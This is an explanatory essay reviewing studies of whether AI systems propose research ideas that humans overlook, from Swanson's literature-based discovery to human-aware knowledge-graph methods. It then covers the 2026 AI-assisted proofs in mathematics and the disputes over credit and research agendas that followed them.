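In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the human ideas that AI rarely produces are any good. They used college admissions essays, unusual uses for a brick and a knife, and advice for a student whose roommate steals food from the restaurant where they both work. They scored each human response on how far it lay from the main clusters of GPT-5-mini's responses and whether it fell between clusters. They compared this score with nine outcomes, such as creativity ratings and the essay writers' later college grades.

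Human responses further from the AI's did better on five of the outcomes and about the same on the other four. Essays one standard deviation further away were rated, on average, 0.33 standard deviations more creative. Moon and colleagues also compared people's suggested uses for a brick with those from 66 models. The models still did not cover some of the human ideas, and human raters judged those ideas to be somewhat more original.

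These results are good evidence that the ideas AI leaves out are not just bad ones, but weaker evidence that they are especially good. Most of the gains were in creativity or originality, and people tend to rate an idea as original partly because it is unusual. College grades reflect the writer more than the idea. For the advice to the student, distance from the AI responses had almost no relationship with overall quality or effectiveness.

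Terwiesch and colleagues found the opposite in their product task, where they measured quality by asking college-age people whether they would buy the product. Purchase intent was about three percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of distance between a human idea and the nearest GPT-4 idea. GPT-4 also supplied 35 of the 40 most popular ideas, although people supplied half of the 400 ideas.

The two studies may disagree because they used different standards of success. An essay can stand out by being unusual, while a product has to appeal to many buyers. Being unusual seems to help in research too, but a strange hypothesis is valuable only if it also turns out to be true or useful. Neither study shows how often the scientific ideas that AI misses would turn out that way.

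### What happens when people carry out the ideas

As with papers that use AI, an agent's ideas can each look novel even if the set is repetitive. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also describes this problem.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 experts in language processing to write one research idea each, and had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that reviewers could not recognise their source from the writing. Reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the experts' ideas. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated per topic were not near-duplicates, even though its prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

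In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 other researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one. These researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
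|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, because there were only 24 AI projects and 19 human ones. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did. The AI ideas' scores may also have fallen further because the agent kept the ideas that a model ranked highest from a large pool, which favours ideas that look good as proposals.

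Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so a current system might do better, especially in another field. But the experts could also have done better. Of the 49 experts, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. So the experiments compared the agent's selected ideas with fairly ordinary ones from the experts.

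## AI designed to propose what scientists would overlook

The narrow range of ideas that AI research agents propose may come partly from learning from the published literature, but what a system proposes also depends on what its designers tell it to search for. Some researchers have built systems that search the same literature for promising links its authors are unlikely to notice.

### Two literatures that did not cite each other

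Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began looking for such links in the 1980s. He thought specialisation had let scientists keep up with their own small literatures but made them miss connections between those literatures. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the method. One group of papers might show that A affects B, and another that B affects disease C. Anyone who read both would suspect that A affects C. If neither group cites the other, and other papers rarely or never cite the two together, nobody may have considered both.

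In Swanson's first example, A was fish oil and C was Raynaud's syndrome. One of the Bs was blood thickness, which is abnormally high in some Raynaud's patients and which a component of fish oil can reduce. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) later reported a trial that gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, patients taking fish oil lasted a median of 47 minutes in the cold before an attack, up from 31. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease.

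By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had published seven such examples. One linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through 11 indirect connections, and more than 12 research groups later reported supporting evidence. But seven selected examples can't show how often links of this kind hold up. Swanson and Smalheiser aimed only to point out connections worth testing. Their software listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common, and a subject expert had to judge which were meaningful.

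### Predicting what scientists will find

Swanson looked for literatures that were isolated from each other. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) also took into account what scientists had worked on and with whom. They reasoned that a scientist is more likely to test whether a material has some property after working on both the material and the property, or after working on one and collaborating with someone who knows the other.

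They built a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. A program takes random walks through the network, starting at a property such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that can be reversed). It picks a random paper that mentions the property, then an author or material from that paper, then another paper involving that author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. If a ferroelectricity researcher has also published on lead titanate, some walks will pass from the property to the material through that person. Few walks will pass between two subjects that no scientists connect.

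Sourati and Evans took 250,000 walks for each property, using papers from the previous five years. They removed the authors' names from the walks and trained an embedding model on what remained, treating each walk as a sentence. Their predictions were the 50 materials closest to the property. For comparison, they used a model trained on the text of abstracts, with no information about authors.

With literature from before 2001, the new method was on average about twice as precise as the text model at predicting the materials that scientists would link to three energy-related properties by 2018. It was 43% more precise at matching existing drugs to 100 diseases they might treat. For COVID-19, 38% of the drugs it predicted as of the start of 2020 entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of the text model's. Sourati and Evans describe this advantage as 350 to 400%, but 38% is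 3.8 times 10%, or 280% higher.

Information about authors accounts for only part of these gains. The method still did substantially better than the text model when the walks ignored authors, perhaps because it also ignored most of the vague words in abstracts. The researchers isolated the effect of author information more cleanly by training a second type of model with and without it. Adding this information raised precision from 48% to 62% for thermoelectric materials (which turn heat into electricity), from 50% to 58% for ferroelectric ones and from 58% to 74% for solar-cell materials.

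These predictions are also about what scientists will study, not what works. A COVID-19 drug counted as a success if it entered a trial, whatever the trial found. A material counted once a paper mentioned it together with words related to the property. The results are good evidence that scientists' next steps can be predicted from what they and their colleagues already know. They don't show that those steps were poor choices, since people with relevant experience may also be the best placed to choose.

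The accuracy of such forecasts also depends on the number of walks. Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, repeated the materials and COVID-19 tests with different numbers of walks. More walks did not always help, and the best number was usually clear only in hindsight. They propose comparing the candidates closest to the property with those closest to materials already known to have it, and choosing the number of walks at which agreement between the two lists levels off. When they counted discoveries recovered from a fairly long list of candidates, this method came within about two percentage points of the best achievable result on average.

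### Turning the prediction around

A system that can predict what scientists will study can also be used to propose what they won't. Sourati and Evans gave each material two scores. One measures plausibility, by how close the material and a given property are in the text model. The other measures how far apart they are in the network of papers and authors. A setting called β, from −1 to 1, determines how the scores combine. Only plausibility counts at zero, and it doesn't count at all at −1 or 1. Negative values favour ideas that scientists are well placed to think of, and positive values favour "alien" ideas that they are not.

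In a hypothetical example of the effect of positive β, the combined score is (1 − β) × plausibility + β × distance, with both measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Material | Plausibility | Distance | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and plausible | 2.0 | −1.0 | **2.0** | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Unfamiliar but plausible | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | **1.5** | 1.3 |
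| Remote and implausible | −1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.3 | **1.8** |

A small positive β picks the material that scientists have a good chance of missing, while a large one picks nonsense.

As expected, scientists discovered fewer of the proposals as β rose, and for most properties they took longer to reach the ones they did discover. None of the COVID-19 proposals made with β above 0.4 entered a trial during the study.

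Sourati and Evans judged the untested proposals with calculations from physics and biology. For thermoelectric materials they used a simulated "power factor", one component of how well a material turns heat into electricity. For diseases they measured how close a drug's targets lie to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. Average scores stayed high until β reached about 0.4, well after the chance that scientists would make the discovery had fallen. In the cases they examined, the alien proposals scored higher than published discoveries over part of the range. Values of 0.2 to 0.3 most consistently gave proposals that were both promising and unlikely to come from scientists.

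Sourati and Evans take this as a sign that scientists have crowded into areas with diminishing returns. They may be right, but a simulation leaves out many of the reasons for choosing a material, such as its cost, toxicity and stability. The comparison is also biased in favor of the alien materials, because a published "discovery" could be a paper that mentions a material only to say that it performs badly. Calculations were available for fewer than half of the properties. The results are a good reason to test some of the proposals in a laboratory, which the study did not do.

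### A test on AI research itself

*The Alien Space of Science* applies a similar idea to 16,068 papers on language models. Researchers in this field publish so widely that almost any two topics are at most two steps apart in a network of authors, so distance barely distinguishes one pair of topics from another. The study instead breaks the papers into 273 recurring ideas and trains two small models. One estimates whether a set of ideas could belong in the same paper, and the other estimates whether any group of authors is in a position to combine them, based on what those authors have published.

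To test this, they built everything from papers published before 2025, ranked 1.14 million combinations of three ideas, and counted how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025. They considered a combination new if no earlier paper had contained all three ideas.

| Weight on avoiding existing authors | Combinations that appeared in 2025 | New combinations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
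| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice (expected) | 21 | 12 |

With a moderate weight, the method found more new combinations than with plausibility alone. At 0.6, however, it was only slightly better than chance, and the researchers used a weight of 0.7 to generate their own ideas. Those ideas may still have been good, because a combination counts as a hit only if scientists thought of it within a year. A perfect list of ideas that they would overlook would therefore score zero, but the test can't distinguish such a list from a worthless one.

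The researchers therefore also judged the ideas directly. Their method generated 300 ideas, equivalent to 225 distinct ones by one measure. Claude Opus 4.7, choosing from the same 273 building blocks in separate requests, produced the equivalent of 57. This rose to 198 when Claude could see its whole list as it wrote, so this simple change produced most of the gain in variety.

Ten human raters gave the alien ideas and Claude's ideas the same average quality score, 4.03. Random combinations scored slightly lower, at 3.75. The same model had written up every idea, and a good writer can make almost any combination sound reasonable.

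The differences between the methods were clearer when the ideas were carried out. An automated system ran computer experiments on ten ideas from each method and wrote reports, which another model compared with their sources hidden. On a scale where 1 is the best rank, the alien ideas averaged 0.63, Claude's 0.57 and the random ones 0.30. With only ten ideas each, the small lead over Claude could easily be luck, but the gap between alien and random ideas suggests that the plausibility score is useful.

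Some of Claude's ideas also became more conventional during the experiments. Two of its ten ideas concerned interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but eight of its ten final reports did. None of the alien ideas changed in this way. An agent may therefore need steering away from familiar topics both when it chooses a question and while it does the research.

### Unusual proposals in the laboratory

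Laboratory tests of unusual AI proposals have been small. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 for new pairs of affordable drugs that might work together against a type of breast cancer cell while sparing healthy cells. It proposed 12 pairs of drugs for other conditions, including a cholesterol drug paired with a treatment for alcoholism. The researchers could not find any of the pairs in the cancer literature.

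Five of the 12 pairs had positive synergy scores, meaning that the two drugs together did more than the better one alone. Three scored higher than both pairs of standard cancer drugs the researchers used for comparison. Given these results, GPT-4 suggested four more pairs. Three of them had positive scores, although these mostly reused drugs that had already done well.

This shows that a model can propose combinations that are unpublished and worth further study. But the researchers did not test random pairs of similar drugs, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 chose better than chance. Synergy in a dish is also a poor guide to treatment. One of the two standard pairs had a negative score, although doctors use those drugs.

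Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on its Gemini models, has produced more laboratory results but is not designed to look for ideas scientists would overlook. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, several of which killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Oncologists chose which of its 30 highest-ranked candidates to test, preferring drugs that act on processes already thought to matter in the disease. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted experiments, but it would also filter out many of the strangest ideas. In another test, Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria that a research group had already found but not published. This is an impressive prediction of a discovery scientists had made, but it doesn't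 show that Co-Scientist can find what they would miss.

### Giving different researchers different ideas

A popular AI system could send many researchers in the same direction, even if each idea suits the person who receives it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to prevent this in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. In a pilot, they gave Claude Haiku the biographies and paper titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers received nearly the same idea, in both cases about measuring uncertainty in medical images.

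On a scale from 0 to 1, the ideas scored 0.77 for how well they fitted the intended researcher but averaged 0.59 for the others, so swapping ideas between researchers would not have solved the problem.

Their method, DivAlign, has four stages:

1. A model summarises each researcher's past work, tools and unsolved problems.
2. It proposes five directions for each researcher.
3. It scores each direction on whether the researcher could carry it out, understand the relevant literature and learn something new.
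4. A program assigns one direction at a time, choosing the one with the highest fit after subtracting 0.2 times its similarity to the closest direction already assigned.

For example, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.62. One with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.68, so the program ranks it higher.

A model proposed five research directions for each of 95 AI researchers. When each researcher received the best-fitting one, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.66. DivAlign lowered this to 0.61 and kept 99.9% of the fit. A stronger model proposed directions that were more alike, so better models may need this kind of correction more.

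The main weakness is that the same model wrote the directions and scored their fit. Nobody carried out DivAlign's ideas. Sixteen human experts did prefer its sets of ideas for variety and quality, but only over those from the simplest method, which produced one idea per person from a short profile.

Unlike the alien methods, DivAlign is also aimed at herding. It steers researchers away from one another but keeps each of them close to their own expertise. Its suggestions may therefore be easier to act on, since scientists face a penalty when they change topic. But it will not often produce an idea like Swanson's, which no one in either field was well placed to have.

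### What the search objective cannot fix

All of these systems rely on existing knowledge to estimate what is plausible. Sourati and Evans's text model learns from abstracts, so a link that contradicts the published consensus will probably score badly even if it is true. Their physical calculations depend less on what scientists have chosen to study, but still rely on accepted theory. The method in *The Alien Space of Science* can only recombine published ideas.

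A link may be missing from the literature because scientists tested it and found nothing. In *Toward a more scientific science* (Azoulay and Graff-Zivin, 2018), Evans describes busy research areas as full of "unmarked failures" that scientists are bound to repeat. Suppose a system finds 100 equally plausible links that no paper mentions. Laboratories have already tested 50 of them and found nothing, and ten of the other 50 are real. A system that reads only published papers will be right 10% of the time, but one with access to the failures could be right 20% of the time. The problem is probably less serious for very remote links, which fewer laboratories will have tested. Scientists may also have avoided a link because it is dangerous, and *The Alien Space of Science* warns against using its method without a dedicated safety analysis in fields where that is likely.

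Someone must also decide how unusual the AI's ideas should be. Suppose a conventional idea has a 20% chance of being right and a 90% chance of soon being tested by another laboratory anyway. The chance that it adds something others would have missed is 20% × 10%, or 2%. For an unusual idea with a 5% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being tested by someone else, that chance is 4.5%. For a very strange idea with a 1% chance of being right, it is at most 1%, even if no one else would test it.

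The unusual idea scores best on this measure, but it fails 19 times in 20. A laboratory that can run cheap simulations could accept that failure rate, while a student with time for only one project might not. The measure also does not count the benefit of reaching an expected discovery sooner, which could matter a lot for a treatment. Someone who cared mainly about speed, or about publishing before a rival, would choose a negative β. Sourati and Evans warn that their system could become a "scoop-machine", used to take discoveries that other scientists were about to make.

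## Mathematics in 2026: who chose the problems AI solved

AI systems designed to find overlooked ideas have few confirmed discoveries so far. The AI discoveries that made headlines in 2026 answered questions that mathematicians had been asking for decades, so they are much better evidence that AI can solve problems people have chosen than that it can choose problems itself.

### Three problems with long histories

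Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. David Hilbert included it in his 1900 list of problems, and a century later the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

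The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This question became another Millennium problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid starting at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it, which is enough to settle the official problem. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved with heavy AI assistance that blowup can happen without any outside force.

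The third problem is how quickly a computer can multiply two large grids of numbers, called matrices. The usual method takes about *n*³ steps for grids with *n* rows and columns. Volker Strassen found a faster one in 1969, and later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Ignoring constant factors, multiplying grids with 10,000 rows and columns would take about a billion steps with an exponent of 9/4, compared with a trillion for the usual method and 100 million with an exponent of 2.

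This result is a counterexample to the fear that AI can only repeat what its training literature assumes. Mathematicians who had written about the problem mostly expected 2, and the system proved otherwise. But the field had set the question, and while a proof can correct a mistaken expectation, there is no comparable way to correct a dull choice of topic.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that people made many of the choices in the project. By its account, OpenAI's staff decided to try all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents and added some easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled the unforced version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium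 problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents found many of the mathematical ideas, but nothing in the account suggests that they chose which problem to pursue.

Companies also chose mathematics as a field, for reasons largely unrelated to which questions matter most. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, lists three: a computer can check a proof, the work needs no laboratory, and there is a large, high-quality literature to learn from. Scientists who use AI similarly tend to favour topics with plenty of data.

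### The race to Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on fluid equations for most of a year, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. In a statement released with their results, Buckmaster credits the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups driven by an outside force. Tao (2026) explains that the approach repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower flow amplifies the ripples until they take over, and the next round begins. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rough force, but by 15 August Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth one.

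On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and started its own project. A group of about 10,000 agents had a Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the project's first agent began work. OpenAI then contacted Buckmaster and learned that he and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. The pair released their work early, and OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

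Buckmaster finds the similarity suspicious. He writes that he knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the Millennium problem with a smooth force, and that a model would not arrive at this route in a few days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, but he also says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data.

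OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. In its announcement, it said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system in any way, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

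The choice of route is weaker evidence than Buckmaster suggests. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow a smooth force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to its agents, so the agents could have tried a force without a tip. The timing is stronger evidence, since OpenAI itself says that a rumour prompted the project.

The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI offered him authorship of a paper on its result, but that its researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because Alpöge works at Anthropic. He also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Bubeck denies making a threat and says the offers were meant to help.

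Whoever is right, this was partly herding. OpenAI joined the race because it wrongly believed that others were winning it. Its decision still had some independent basis, because its new model had just improved sharply and a rumoured solution is some evidence that a problem has become solvable. But the race drew resources away from other questions, with about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) the agents produced going to Navier–Stokes.

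The race also harmed the quality of the work, as races do in structural biology. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable. He apologised for the results and called the Euler paper "AI slop". *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) notes that by 20 November Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had a human-readable proof for the unforced Euler equations. OpenAI's agents had already settled that question in September. The second proof is valuable to anyone who wants to understand why the answer is true, though someone who only wanted the answer might call it a duplicate.

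### The medallists' objection

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Tao (2026) gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding.

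The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks. Solving one used to be a reliable sign of new methods. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those methods until students could learn them from a textbook. They fear that companies will produce true statements faster than anyone can absorb them, and that fewer people will learn to formulate new questions. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

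Tao (2026) had made a similar argument about Navier–Stokes a few days before OpenAI's proof. He pointed out that engineers and forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, so the answer would not transform weather prediction. He argued that much of the problem's value lay in what people would learn while trying to solve it, and that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

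This seems right about why the problems were worth choosing, but it is less clear that AI proofs will remain impossible to learn from. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days of the 17-million-line Riemann proof, a version of 76,000 lines had appeared, more than 200 times shorter, and that outside checks also confirmed it. The shorter version is still far from a textbook chapter. Mathematicians' success or failure in extracting new methods from it will be better evidence than either side has now.

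Other mathematicians reject part of the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which made later lessons much easier to understand. But Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, thinks mathematicians fall on a spectrum from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding to solve problems, and he does not want to call either group wrong.

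M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, blames the profession's own incentives in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that universities have spent decades rewarding papers and citations, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing results. Critics of biomedical research make much the same complaint about publishing pressure. If he is right, AI companies have amplified a distortion that people built into mathematics.

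The companies have said less about the argument itself. Dan Roberts, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that rapid progress could be disruptive and said the company wanted more discussion with mathematicians. In October OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation. The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September, replied that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026).

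Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, gave a fuller reply in the same *Proofs and Prompts* article. Nguyen argues that mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand, and that a large influx of machine proofs may force them to think harder about what is worth understanding. If so, AI would make the choice of questions more important for people, at least for a while.

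### Working through the neglected problems

AI has also worked on problems that few people were studying. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued online. Some are famous, but many had received little attention. In September 2026, Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* reported that AI had contributed substantially to solving dozens of the Erdős problems over the previous year.

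Tony Feng and colleagues give an early example in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They ran a Google model on 700 problems that the catalogue listed as open. An automated check discarded most of the attempts, and experts examined the rest. The project resolved 13 problems. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed to be new. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than hard.

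Five new solutions from 700 problems is one in 140. At that rate, a mathematician who spent a month on each problem would need almost 12 years to find one solution, so it was sensible to ignore most of the list. That reason doesn't apply to a system that can attempt the whole list quickly. This is good evidence that AI can reduce neglect caused by limited time, even if it doesn't make famous problems less attractive.

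These solutions are weaker evidence that AI chooses questions well. Erdős posed the problems, Bloom collected them, and researchers decided to work through the list. Which problems got solved then depended on what the system could do, which favours easy problems over important ones. *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) reports that Oum Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, worries that attacking problems in bulk and solving a few could cut off the field's young shoots and leave a wasteland. Easy open problems are useful for training students, so solving them may have a downside that a count of solutions leaves out. But a student can still learn from a solved problem, as Gowers did with a case of Fermat's theorem that Leonhard Euler had proved two centuries earlier.

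### The argument over who should choose

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) gives a practical reason why people who want to keep choosing mathematical questions should keep understanding mathematics. Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask an expert or a machine for answers. Heidari and Mohseni's argument, by contrast, would apply even if an AI picked the right questions. Cohn's argument could eventually support letting AI choose the questions, because if choosing well depends on understanding, an AI that understood a field better than its researchers might also choose better.

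In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that reliance on AI could lead to scientific monocultures, in which the questions and methods best suited to AI crowd out others. Scientists may then believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help to test. The companies' preference for mathematics fits this concern, since they chose it partly because a computer can check the answers. But this preference does not show that mathematicians have abandoned other questions.

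The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that mathematicians themselves decided that the seven Millennium problems deserved more attention and put prizes on them. His point is fair, but it supports the medallists in one respect, because a target that served people's purposes when only people could reach it may now need replacing.

*The Alien Space of Science* is based on the best argument for letting AI propose the agenda, which is that people overlook promising ideas. The matrix result adds to it, because if many experts were wrong about the answer to one of their central questions, they may also be wrong about which neglected questions are promising. But they were right that this question was worth asking, and being wrong about an answer is only indirect evidence of poor judgement about questions.

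Doğan asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and go no further. One possible reason is that good questions are harder to recognise than correct proofs. Tao notes that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof but disagree about which mathematics is interesting or fruitful. A company can train a model on millions of proofs that a computer has marked right or wrong, but it has no comparable way to mark research questions. AI agents in other fields have so far rarely posed new ones.

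Faster proofs could help with this. Researchers could collect new questions from both mathematicians and AI systems, hide who proposed each one, and give each the same amount of AI effort. Mathematicians could then judge which ones led to useful methods or further questions. Exploring a question once took years, so few people could have run such a comparison. Now the slow part would be understanding the results well enough to judge them.
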